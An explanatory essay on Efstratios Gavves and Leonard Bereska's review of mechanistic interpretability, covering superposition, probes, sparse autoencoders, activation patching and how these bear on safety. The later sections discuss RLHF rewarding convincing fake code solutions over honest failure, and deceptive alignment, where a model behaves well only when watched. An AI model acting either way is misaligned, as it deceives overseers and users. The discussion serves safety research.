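# Efstratios Gavves on mechanistic interpretability as a route to AI safety

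## Gavves, the 2024 review and its basic concepts

Efstratios Gavves is a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who works mainly on video, dynamics and causality. His main contribution to AI safety is *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a long review he wrote with his doctoral student Leonard Bereska. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a trained neural network into algorithms and concepts that people can understand.

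A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is called the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights through a very large number of small corrections, and no programmer writes the resulting procedure. Developers can therefore measure how a network behaves on the inputs they try without knowing how it reaches its answers or what it will do on other inputs. Bereska and Gavves hold that understanding how these systems work internally is critical for keeping them aligned with human values and could help prevent catastrophes as they grow more powerful.

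### Gavves's career and the origin of the review

Gavves was born in Nuremberg in 1985 and earned his doctorate in Amsterdam in September 2014 with the thesis *Nuances in visual recognition*, according to *E. Gavves, 1985*, his entry in the University of Amsterdam's register of academics. As a postdoctoral researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, he worked on video representations that capture change over time. *Efstratios Gavves*, a biography from the Greek AI research unit Archimedes, credits him with bringing Siamese algorithms to object tracking in 2016. These algorithms use two copies of one network to compare a picture of the object with regions of later frames, and take the best match as its new position.

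In 2020 he won a European Research Council Starting Grant, worth about €1.5 million over five years, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Efstratios Gavves receives European research grant* (2020). The grant funds EVA (Expectational Visual Artificial Intelligence), a project to develop algorithms that learn from video to predict possible futures. Since 2021 he has also worked on causal representation learning, which tries to use raw data to recover the hidden variables that produced it. In November 2026 the University of Amsterdam's page *Efstratios Gavves* listed him as an associate professor.

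Little of this relates to AI safety, and Gavves does not appear to have published a solo statement on it. On his homepage, he describes a vision of "Embodied General Intelligence" and of AI that joins the digital and physical worlds. The abstract of his talk *Grounding Foundation Models in Reality with Physics- and Causality-informed World Models* calls general intelligence in robots "the quintessential goal for AI" and proposes building physical and causal knowledge into the models that robots learn from. Neither text contains an argument about risk.

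Bereska, by contrast, introduces himself on his own page as an AI safety researcher. He lists mechanistic interpretability as his method and mentions his part in the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam, which runs reading groups and events. He seems to have started in his supervisor's field. The University of Amsterdam's list of Gavves's publications includes a joint paper from 2022 on the continual learning of dynamical systems. Their 2023 paper on language models as simulators dealt with alignment. The progress report *Expectational Visual Artificial Intelligence* on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, shows that Bereska belonged to the EVA team. The report also lists objectives in temporal AI safety next to those in machine learning and vision, so safety work had at least a small part in a grant about video.

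The review's acknowledgements begin with "I am grateful" and thank eleven people, but not Gavves. The most likely explanation is that Bereska, the first author, did most of the writing and Gavves supervised. Its claims still belong to both men because both are credited as authors.

Bereska and Gavves first posted the review in April 2024 and published a revised version that August in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They present it as the first comprehensive treatment of a field whose earlier introductions were scattered across blog posts and reading lists. It first places the mechanistic approach among other kinds of interpretability, then sets out core concepts and hypotheses, describes methods, surveys and classifies current research, assesses the field's relevance to safety, and closes with challenges and future directions. A year later, the same journal published a second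 large review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Sharkey and co-authors (2025), which concentrated on what the field had yet to solve.

### Four kinds of interpretability

Bereska and Gavves sort the ways of explaining a network into four kinds, going from the outside in.

Behavioral interpretability treats the network as a black box and studies how its outputs change with its inputs, for instance by comparing two sentences that differ in one word. Attributional interpretability estimates how much each pixel or word contributed to a prediction, using gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. Concept-based interpretability looks inside the network for high-level concepts such as truth or sentiment, often by training a small classifier to detect the concept from the activations. Mechanistic interpretability starts from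 the smallest parts, the neurons, features and connections, and aims to explain step by step how they turn an input into an output, ideally in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

Bereska and Gavves liken the move toward studying a network's internals to psychology's change from behaviorism, which studied only observable conduct, to cognitive neuroscience. The comparison suits the first and last kinds of interpretability but fits the middle less well, because the border between concept-based and mechanistic work is unclear. Representation engineering, which they class as concept-based, also changes a network's internals, for example by strengthening a concept such as honesty. They distinguish mechanistic work chiefly by its ambition to reverse engineer everything and its motivation by AI safety. These are aims, so whether work counts as mechanistic depends largely on what a researcher hopes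 to achieve with tools that others also use.

### Features and polysemantic neurons

The review treats features as the basic parts of a network and defines them in two ways. Under the first definition, features are the fundamental units of a network's representations "that cannot be further decomposed into simpler independent factors". The authors compare them to cells in biology.

To make "cannot be decomposed" precise, Bereska and Gavves borrow a criterion from Joshua Engels and colleagues, who published it in 2024. A candidate feature is reducible if some transformation splits it into two parts, a and b, whose joint probability distribution has one of two forms:

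- It is separable, p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), which means that the parts vary independently. A pattern that encodes the color and the size of an object, where neither gives information about the other, is really two features.
- It is a mixture, p(a, b) = w p₁(a, b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b), where p₁ has fewer dimensions than the whole. This covers patterns that never occur together and only happen to share a space.

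A feature is something that no transformation can break down further. Engels and colleagues wrote this criterion for patterns in the input, and Bereska and Gavves propose extending it to abstract concepts that arise only inside the network. The extension is hard to apply because nobody can try every possible transformation, and for an abstract concept it is not obvious which data to use when calculating the probabilities.

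Under this definition, people need not be able to recognize a feature. The authors considered defining features as human-understandable patterns but rejected that definition, partly because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice that still fool a network. Some researchers take these as a sign that networks rely on real regularities in the data that people do not perceive. The choice is sensible if the goal is to describe what a network computes, but it fits poorly with the goal of translating the computation into human concepts. If more capable models learn stranger features, as the authors consider possible, even a correct list of those features might be hard for people to understand.

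Neurons were the obvious first candidates for features. If each neuron stood for one concept, a researcher could interpret a network by going through its neurons and connections one at a time. Some neurons do stand for one concept, and researchers call them monosemantic. Many others, particularly in transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The review's example is a neuron that activates for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars.

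Bereska and Gavves list three possible causes of polysemantic neurons. The simplest is that the directions in which a network stores features may not line up with individual neurons. For example, the activations of two neurons form a vector with two entries, and a network might store "cat" along the direction (1, 1) and "car" along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, but the first neuron responds to both. The second cause is noise during training. Dropout, for instance, randomly switches off neurons, which favors networks that spread a feature over several neurons. The third is superposition, in which a layer encodes more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Polysemantic neurons alone therefore don't prove superposition, because the first two causes can produce them even when a layer has enough neurons for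 all its features.

### Superposition in a toy model

The superposition hypothesis starts from the observation that the world contains far more concepts worth representing than a layer has neurons. A layer with n neurons has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more than n features in that layer if it accepts a little interference between them.

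Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a small model in 2022 to find out when this bargain pays, and the review reproduces it. The input is a vector x with one entry per feature. The model compresses x into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild the input from it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of the matrix W are the directions of the features in the compressed space. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, b is a vector of constants, and the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the error, which is the sum of aᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)² over all features and inputs, where aᵢ is the importance of feature i.

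A case with three features and two dimensions is small enough to work by hand. Let b be zero and let the three columns of W be unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The product of each vector with itself is 1, and the product of any two different ones is −1/2. That −1/2 is the interference.

Suppose only the first feature is active, so x = (1, 0, 0). Then h = w₁, and multiplying by Wᵀ gives (1, −1/2, −1/2). The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the output is (1, 0, 0). The model has recovered the input exactly, although it compressed three features into two dimensions.

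Now let the first two features be active together, with x = (1, 1, 0). Then h = w₁ + w₂. Its products with w₁ and w₂ are both 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and its product with w₃ is −1. After the ReLU, the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right features active but each at half strength. When all three features are active, the vectors cancel and h is zero, so the output is (0, 0, 0) and all three features are lost.

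The value of this arrangement depends on how often features occur together. The alternative without superposition gives two features an axis each and drops the third, which gives an error of 1 whenever the third feature occurs. If the features are equally important, each occurs independently with probability p, and b stays at zero, the alternative has an average error of p. The three overlapping directions have an average error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³, because they produce errors only when features occur together. At p = 0.1, superposition has an error of 0.0165 and the alternative 0.1, so superposition is about six times better. At p = 0.5, superposition is slightly worse, with an error of 0.5625 against 0.5. The two break even at a p of about 0.46. Superposition is therefore better only when features are sparse, meaning absent most of the time. The trained models show the same pattern. With five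 features and two dimensions, the network represents more of the features as sparsity rises from 0 to 0.9.

Much of the evidence comes from models this simple, as the review acknowledges. For language models, it cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons at a time. They found many features spread over combinations of neurons in early layers, as superposition predicts, but also found neurons dedicated to single higher-level features in middle layers. Superposition is therefore probably common in real networks but uneven, and an analysis that works in one layer may not work in the next.

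The hypothesis also leads to the review's second definition, taken from later work at Anthropic, in which features are the elements that a network would assign to individual neurons if it had enough neurons. On this view, the observed network is a compressed copy of a larger, sparser one in which every neuron has a single meaning, and reverse engineering means undoing the compression. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that attempt this by rewriting activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Engineers have also tried to prevent the compression. One altered activation function increased the number of monosemantic neurons but made the remaining neurons harder to interpret.

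The second definition refers to a network that nobody has trained, so it gives no direct way to check a proposed list of features. A researcher who enlarges the dictionary may get a different list.

### Are features directions?

The toy model and sparse autoencoders also assume what the review calls the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features are directions in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends along a feature's direction, the more strongly that feature is present. One reason to expect this is that networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, and a single multiplication can read off a direction, while a more complex encoding would take several layers to decode.

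The evidence is broad. Arithmetic on word vectors gives meaningful results, simple linear classifiers can read many concepts from activations, and adding a vector to a language model's activations can steer its output. One apparent exception turned out to be linear too. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on move sequences from the board game Othello and found that they could reconstruct the board from its activations only with a non-linear classifier. They had tried to read which squares held black pieces and which held white. Neel Nanda and colleagues later showed that a linear classifier was enough to read which squares belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent. When researchers fail to find a direction, they may only be looking for the wrong concept.

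Another exception has held up. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and the months of the year in the same way. Interventions, which change activations deliberately to see what depends on them, confirmed that the models use these circles to solve problems such as which day comes three days after Friday. On a circle with seven evenly spaced days, adding three days to Friday is a turn of about 154 degrees that ends on Monday, whereas on a straight line it would run past the end of the week. No single direction represents the circle, and the two coordinates of a point on it are not independent, so they do not count as two separate features.

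Bereska and Gavves call this a "clear and convincing existence proof" of non-linear representations and keep the hypothesis as a useful simplification. That seems fair, though "non-linear" may overstate the problem, since a circle lies in a plane and linear methods can find planes. The result refutes only the strict version of the hypothesis, in which every feature has exactly one dimension. The review's two definitions of a feature also give different results for the weekdays. Under the first, the circle is a feature because it resists decomposition. Under the second, a larger network would presumably give each day its own neuron, and a list of those seven neurons would omit the order of the days, which the computation uses.

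### Circuits, motifs and universality

Features describe what a network represents. The review uses the term "circuit" for a part of the network that computes later features from earlier ones, and that consists of these features and the weights connecting them. An induction circuit, for example, continues repeated patterns in text. When a word recurs, the circuit finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned "Leonard Bereska" once, the circuit makes "Bereska" more likely after the next "Leonard".

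By 2024 researchers had fully explained only small networks trained on narrow tasks such as addition. In larger models they had traced circuits for single behaviors, which are very small parts of what such models can do. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they explained how the model decides which of two people in a sentence receives something, and how it judges whether one number is greater than another. In Chinchilla, a much larger model from DeepMind, they studied how the model answers multiple-choice questions.

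Interpretability work would go faster if results carried over from one model to the next. Bereska and Gavves use the word motif for a feature or circuit that recurs across models and tasks. Examples include induction circuits and the curve detector, a feature in many vision networks that responds to curved edges at a particular angle. Such recurrences suggest the universality hypothesis, which Bereska and Gavves split into two versions. Weak universality holds that networks converge on analogous solutions that follow common principles, but that the specific features and circuits vary with factors such as the architecture and the random initial weights. Strong universality holds that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques.

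Motifs support both weak and strong universality, as do studies in which separately trained networks develop similar representations. The review adds a parallel from neuroscience, where different species share similar neural structures, and a mathematical result on why certain features should emerge universally. This evidence does not favor one version over the other, because networks could share a few parts and differ greatly in the rest. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues tested the question more directly by training small networks on group composition, a family of mathematical operations that includes addition on a clock face, and comparing the circuits that emerged. The networks shared a general type of algorithm but differed in the components they used to carry it out. Bereska and Gavves conclude that the evidence supports weak universality but not strong.

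This answer makes it harder to inspect AI systems for safety. Under strong universality, a circuit that researchers had identified for some dangerous behavior would look the same in the next model. If only the weak version holds, researchers can use earlier findings to decide what sort of mechanism to look for, but they have to find it again in every new model, and failing to find the familiar circuit does not show that the behavior is absent.

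## The review's methods: observing a network and intervening on it

Researchers depend heavily on their methods when they have to look for a mechanism again in every new model. Bereska and Gavves sort these methods into eleven families and compare them along four dimensions.

Causal nature separates observational methods, which read a network's activations without changing them, from interventional methods, which change something inside the network. Learning phase separates post-hoc methods, which analyze a trained network, from intrinsic methods, which are meant to make a network easier to interpret by changing how it is built or trained. Locality is the scope of the analysis, from a single neuron to the whole network. Comprehensiveness is how much of the network's behavior a method is meant to explain. In the table below, families with the same entries share a row.

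| Method family | Causal nature | Learning phase | Locality | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization; exemplar methods | Observation | Post-hoc | Local | Partial |
| Probes; structured probes | Observation | Post-hoc | Both | Both |
| Logit lens and variants | Observation | Post-hoc | Global | Partial |
| Sparse autoencoders | Observation | Post-hoc | Both | Comprehensive |
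| Activation patching | Intervention | Post-hoc | Local | Partial |
| Path patching | Intervention | Post-hoc | Both | Both |
| Causal abstraction; hypothesis testing | Intervention | Post-hoc | Global | Comprehensive |
| Intrinsic methods | – | Before or during training | Global | Comprehensive |

The entries describe general tendencies, and causal nature matters most because it determines what researchers can prove with a result. Ten of the eleven families are post-hoc, so the learning phase only separates the intrinsic methods from the rest. The contrast between observing and intervening hardly applies to intrinsic methods, since they shape a network instead of examining a finished one. Bereska and Gavves use "local" in two senses. In the taxonomy it means confined to a small part of the network, but in their survey of current research it means explaining a decision on a particular input.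 A study of one layer across thousands of prompts would be local only in the first sense.

### Probes and the logit lens

The simplest observational methods look for inputs that activate a neuron. Exemplar methods search real inputs, while feature visualization adjusts an artificial input until the neuron responds strongly. Researchers use the results to guess what the neuron represents.

Researchers use a probe to test whether activations contain information about a property chosen in advance. To look for grammatical tense, for example, a researcher would record the activation vector h for many sentences, label each sentence as past or present, and train a small classifier on the pairs. A linear probe computes w · h + b, where training sets the vector w and the number b, and predicts "past" if the result is positive. If the probe is accurate on new sentences, a linear function can extract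 information about tense from the activations.

A more complex probe may compute the property from other information, so its success reveals less about the network. Bereska and Gavves think the linear representation hypothesis largely resolves this problem. If features are directions, the failure of a linear probe suggests that the network does not represent the feature, and a complex probe that then succeeds has computed it from other features. But a researcher who had stopped after the first linear probe failed on the Othello model would have missed its representation of the board.

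Even if a linear probe reads a feature from a network's activations without error, this does not show that the network uses that feature. Suppose a layer's activations are (s, t), where s measures how positive a sentence is and t how long it is, and the next layer computes 3s + 0t. A probe can read the length perfectly from t, but changing t does not change the next layer's output.

Structured probes look for more complex properties such as truth, sometimes without any labels. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2023, looks for a direction that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, as truth should. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues then showed that arbitrary features can satisfy this condition equally well. In their tests, such methods often found prominent but irrelevant features, and the results changed with the wording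 of the prompt. Bereska and Gavves add that a probe of this kind might pick up the knowledge of a simulated character instead of the model's own.

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream, and a final step converts that vector into a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final step to the residual stream at earlier layers to show which word the network would predict if it stopped there. This works because transformers tend to build up their predictions over many layers. But the vectors at earlier layers may not have the form that the final step was trained to convert, so the tuned lens trains a separate translation for each layer.

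Either lens can show that "Rome" is the leading candidate at a layer halfway through a network, but neither can show that the final answer depends on that layer's contents. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, says such readings take little compute but are mainly correlational, and warns that they can be less faithful in intermediate layers.

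### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only the properties that a researcher thinks of testing. A sparse autoencoder needs no such list, because it tries to recover all the features that a layer holds in superposition. It takes the layer's activation vector x, converts it into a longer list of numbers z, and rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x′ = Dz = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

The matrix E and the constants b form the encoder. The decoder is the matrix D, whose columns f₁, f₂ and so on make up the dictionary. Each column is a direction that may correspond to a feature, and zᵢ is the strength with which feature i is present. Training minimizes a loss with two terms:

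L = |x − x′|² + α(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which keeps the autoencoder from discarding information. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, which here is just their sum because none are negative. This penalty favors descriptions that use few features, and the constant α sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

The three vectors from the toy model of superposition show why the penalty is necessary. They add up to zero, so a dictionary that contains all three can describe the activation w₁ exactly in many ways. The lists (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (2, 1, 1) all rebuild it without error. Their penalties are α, 2.5α and 4α, so training favors the first list, in which only the feature that is present has a nonzero value.

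The penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate the strength of features, an effect called shrinkage. If a feature of strength s is present alone and its dictionary vector has length one, the loss is (s − z)² + αz, which is smallest at z = s − α/2. With α = 0.2, the autoencoder estimates a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and a feature of strength 0.05 as zero. One remedy, which Bereska and Gavves cite, uses separate parts of the encoder to decide which features are present and how strong they are.

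A low loss shows that the dictionary describes the activations accurately and briefly, but not that its entries are the features the network computes with. No list of true features exists for a real language model, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Some train language models on transcripts of chess and Othello games, where they know which board positions a good dictionary should contain. Others build toy models with known features, or compare the dictionary with features they have found using labeled data. Mathematical results guarantee a unique dictionary under certain conditions, but they assume that the activations are sparse sums of features, which is the hypothesis in question.

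In 2024, Bereska and Gavves described sparse autoencoders as scalable to state-of-the-art models and able to detect safety-relevant features. In the vision network InceptionV1, sparse autoencoders revealed curve detectors that studying individual neurons had missed.

### Activation patching in two directions

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something. A network suits this kind of experiment well, since they can set any activation to any value and run the same input again. Activation patching does this in four steps, which Bereska and Gavves illustrate with two landmarks:

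1. Run the network on a clean input about the Colosseum, for which it predicts "Rome", and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted input about the Eiffel Tower, for which it predicts "Paris".
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace some activations with the saved ones from the clean run.
4. Compare the outputs. If the prediction changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the replaced activations carry the information that decides the location.

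The change is usually partial, so researchers measure it with the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the patch has closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs.

The choice of corrupted input determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare several inputs to pair with "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" reveal where the network handles the landmark, whereas activations from an Italian version of the sentence reveal where it stores the language. Neither pair detects components that treat both sentences alike. Researchers can also overwrite activations with zeros or with their average over a dataset, but such values may never occur together in normal operation. *Towards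 Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this as a reason to use activations from another real input. If the network fails on such unusual values, the failure may reveal little about how it usually works.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by putting corrupted activations into a clean run. They call this noising, and they call the four-step version denoising. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Suppose component C receives signals from A and B. The table shows what happens to C when a researcher patches only A, with 1 for a clean value and 0 for a corrupted one.

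| Patch | C = A OR B | C = A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising: clean A into the corrupted run | 1 OR 0 = 1, output restored | 1 AND 0 = 0, no change |
| Noising: corrupted A into the clean run | 0 OR 1 = 1, no change | 0 AND 1 = 0, output broken |

Denoising therefore finds components that are sufficient to restore the behavior, and it detects both inputs of an OR gate. Noising finds components that are necessary to maintain the behavior, and it detects both inputs of an AND gate. Bereska and Gavves state this correctly in their main text but reverse it in the caption of the accompanying figure, where they write that patching corrupted activations into a clean run reveals sufficient components for OR, and that patching clean activations into a corrupted run reveals necessary components for AND. The calculation above and the analysis by Heimersheim and Nanda both support the main text. The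 software library *reward-lens* (2026) follows the same convention.

This difference matters for circuit discovery because most methods rely on noising. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a third gate, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute separately to a sum and can be detected by both noising and denoising. They show that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but can miss inputs of OR gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but can miss inputs of AND gates. Combining the two also sorts connections by gate type, since those that only noising finds belong to AND gates and those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates. Fast gradient-based approximations are worse, and with noising they miss OR gates entirely. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, and a small change to one input of an OR gate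 has no effect while the other input is on.

A circuit can therefore reproduce a behavior faithfully and still be incomplete. It only has to include one input to each OR gate, and Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function. A developer who disabled such a circuit to remove a dangerous behavior might leave a backup path intact.

### Self-repair

Some backup components in a network start working only after others are disabled. In the GPT-2 circuit for predicting which of two people receives something, certain attention heads (components that move information between words) copy the right name to the output. When researchers disable one of these heads, others that had contributed little take over. Thomas McGrath and colleagues named this kind of self-repair the hydra effect in 2023, after the monster that grew new heads.

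Self-repair makes important components look less important than they are. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the backups in the hydra study made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, disabling a head that adds 10 to the logit of the right name would lower the logit by only 3. They consider the remaining 30% usually large enough to see, so self-repair weakens the evidence from patching but doesn't eliminate it.

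Bereska and Gavves are more pessimistic. They describe the hydra effect as an internal reorganization that undermines any approach that assumes fixed circuits. They say this makes strong guarantees hard to obtain. "Reorganization" may be too strong a word, because the weights stay the same during the experiment and the backup heads respond to changed inputs. The full circuit is fixed but includes parts that are inactive in normal operation. This makes guarantees hardly easier to obtain, since finding all the inactive parts may require disabling many combinations of components, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components.

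### Tests of whole explanations

Patching a component affects everything downstream of it, so the result does not show which route the effect took. Suppose disabling component A changes the output C, and another component B reads from A. A might influence C only through B, or it might influence C directly while B amplifies the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases. Path patching separates them by replacing only the signal that A sends to one chosen component. If changing the signal A sends directly to C changes the output, some of A's influence does not pass through B.

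Path patching maps the connections between a network's parts but doesn't explain what those parts compute. Causal abstraction tests such an explanation by treating it as a small causal model. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes that it first computes S = x + y and then S + z, with S stored in a particular group of neurons. The researcher gives the network 1, 2 and 3, but replaces that group's activations with those from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the explanation is right, S is now 9 and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If it still outputs 6, S is not stored in those neurons.

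A variable such as S may be encoded along a direction that involves many neurons, so replacing whole neurons can miss it. Distributed alignment search uses gradients to find the directions whose replacement has the predicted effect. The method is supervised because the researcher has to specify the variable beforehand.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by replacing activations in ways that should not change the output if the explanation is right. The researcher writes down a simple computation and states which part of the network carries out each step. If a group of neurons holds only S, replacing its activations for 1, 2 and 3 with those for 2, 1 and 8 should leave the output at 6, because S is 3 in both cases. The researcher makes many such replacements and measures how much of its performance the network keeps.

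Bereska and Gavves rank full causal abstraction as the strictest test and causal scrubbing as the most permissive. They place locally consistent abstractions, which check whether the network and the explanation agree one step after each intervention, between the two. A strict test is harder to pass by accident, but it may reject every explanation short enough to be useful. A permissive test is riskier for safety, because an explanation that preserves performance on the test inputs may leave out a mechanism that those inputs never trigger.

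### Combined methods and their record since 2024

Bereska and Gavves recommend alternating between observation and intervention. Observation takes little enough computation to cover a whole network and find targets for intervention, which can then establish causes that observation cannot. For instance, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features and test them with activation patching. They can also use the logit lens to find the layer at which a prediction appears, then intervene there to check whether the layer matters. The results then guide the next round of observation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* gives much the same advice, recommending lightweight methods for generating hypotheses and causal methods for firm claims. It also warns that causal methods take a lot of computation and that their results can depend on how researchers set up the intervention.

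The combination has exposed a weakness in sparse autoencoders. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) presents a benchmark with four tasks and five models. One part tests whether a method can find the variable that a network uses for a task. Distributed alignment search did best, and the features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. The comparison with distributed alignment search is somewhat unfair, because that method learns which variable to look for. The result against plain neurons is harder to excuse, because sparse autoencoders are meant to provide better units than neurons. But the benchmark measures how well a method finds variables that researchers already know, while the main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they can suggest features nobody had thought to look for.

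*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, still calls sparse autoencoders a key tool for automation because they extract millions of features without supervision. It also describes their failures at length. Some entries in an autoencoder's dictionary of features never activate, and others duplicate each other. A general feature may split into several narrower ones, or lose some of its cases to a more specific feature. Retraining with different random starting values can produce a different dictionary, which makes it hard to regard any one dictionary as the network's true list of features.

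Even a good dictionary describes only the contents of a layer. Explaining a circuit also requires knowing how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Transcoders address this. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the input-output behavior of one of a transformer's MLP blocks, which process each word position separately. It uses many more units than the block but activates only a few at a time. Bereska and Gavves mentioned transcoders briefly as an alternative to sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic made them the basis of circuit tracing. They replaced a model's MLP blocks with transcoders that can write to several later layers, then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer for a given prompt. This produces a graph of the computation in terms of features, many of which people can interpret.

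Circuit tracing comes closer than patching alone to the step-by-step account that researchers want. But its graph describes the substitute model, and the original model may reach the same answer in another way, so researchers still have to intervene on the original to check the graph.

Later surveys have kept parts of the taxonomy. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), which reviews research on what language models know about syntax, classifies 140 mechanistic papers. It keeps causal nature, phase and locality but replaces comprehensiveness with a list of specific methods, of which it finds more than 80. Probing and behavioral tests are the two most common approaches, even in papers that count as mechanistic. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* compares methods by causal strength, the resources and access they require, and their main limitations, which is more useful to someone choosing a method.

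The distinction between observation and intervention has lasted best, though theorists have begun to place both in a single framework. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe patching, causal scrubbing and sparse autoencoders all in terms of causal abstraction. Barez and colleagues organize their survey by topic and say little about causal abstraction, but they make intervention part of the field's definition. They count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims, so a probe qualifies only once someone has used the direction it found to change the model's behavior.

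## What interpretability can do for safety, and what stands in its way

The methods in the review are meant to address the AI risks that Bereska and Gavves had described a year earlier in *Taming Simulators* (2023), a short position paper. They argued that an AI system becomes more dangerous as it grows more capable and general, and especially as it acquires agency, meaning that it pursues goals. They then asked how agency could arise in a language model, which first learns only to predict the next word of a text.

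### Simulators and simulated agents

Bereska and Gavves call a model trained only on prediction a simulator, and the things it portrays in text simulacra. A simulacrum may have no goals, as when a user asks for a description of a forest. If the user asks for a speech in favor of recycling, the model portrays a speaker trying to persuade an audience, although the model itself has no stake in recycling. This picture rests on two hypotheses that the pseudonymous writer janus proposed in 2022 and Bereska and Gavves adopted in their 2024 review.

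The simulation hypothesis holds that a model trained to predict text will, with strong enough optimization, simulate the processes that caused the text. To predict a conversation very well, for example, it may have to reproduce the thinking of the people in it. The mathematics of training supports part of this. Training penalizes the model by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If the true probabilities are p, the average penalty is

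H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can reduce. The second measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. Perfect optimization therefore produces the right probabilities, but very different mechanisms could compute them. The hypothesis also has to assume that simulating the cause is the most efficient way to predict the effect, and Bereska and Gavves present it as an extension of a drive toward efficient compression.

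The review cites models that represent the state of a chess or Othello board, the layout of a maze, and places and times. It uses these examples to answer critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" and think they learn only correlations because they never intervene in the world. The results show that a model can keep track of the situation a text describes, but they are weaker evidence that it simulates the reasoning of the person who wrote the text.

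The prediction orthogonality hypothesis is that a model trained for prediction can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill in pursuing it. In the 2023 paper's example, a good prediction of a story supplies the hero with enemies, which is bad for the hero. Knowing the model's training objective therefore isn't enough to tell what its characters want. The hypothesis implies only that dangerous simulated agents are possible, not how likely they are.

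*Taming Simulators* describes two routes to a dangerous agent, the first of which is a sufficiently powerful simulacrum. As a sign that simulacra could "break out", the paper cites a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that a dialogue model was sentient and wanted his help. The case shows that a model's text can move a person to act, but it doesn't show an agent escaping.

The second route is reinforcement learning, which trains a model to act in ways that earn a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Bereska and Gavves think this builds an agent on top of the simulator. They say it should not count as a reliable alignment method because it "directly optimizes to deceive human evaluators". Their point is sound but overstated, because the training optimizes for approval, and deception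 earns more approval only when evaluators can't detect it. Suppose a model cannot solve a programming task. If raters give an honest admission of failure 0.2 points and a convincing fake solution 0.7, training will favor the fake. If they can run the code and see it fail, the fake loses its advantage.

The paper also describes two good outcomes. In one, a simulator becomes an extension of its user's mind. In the other, models emulate human thought, including moral reasoning, and may outcompete people. Bereska and Gavves consider such an emulation a "potentially worthy successor" and deny that people would lose control as a result. This is hard to follow, since people who have given way to a successor would have little control left. Bereska and Gavves add that emulation would require advances in interpretability, the subject of their next paper.

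### The benefits and risks in the review

Bereska and Gavves hope, first, that interpretability can provide evidence about the risks of advanced AI. Much of the worry rests on theory, such as the argument that a trained network might contain its own search process aimed at a goal its developers never chose. Researchers could look for such a process directly, which the review calls "searching for search". A clear finding could confirm the theory and persuade companies to adopt stricter safety practices.

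They also see uses for interpretability before, during and after training. Developers could design a network to be easier to interpret, watch for early signs of misalignment as it trains, and examine the finished model for dishonesty. Examining the finished model matters most for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Such a model behaves well whenever it expects someone to be watching, so developers have reason to examine its internals as well as its behavior.

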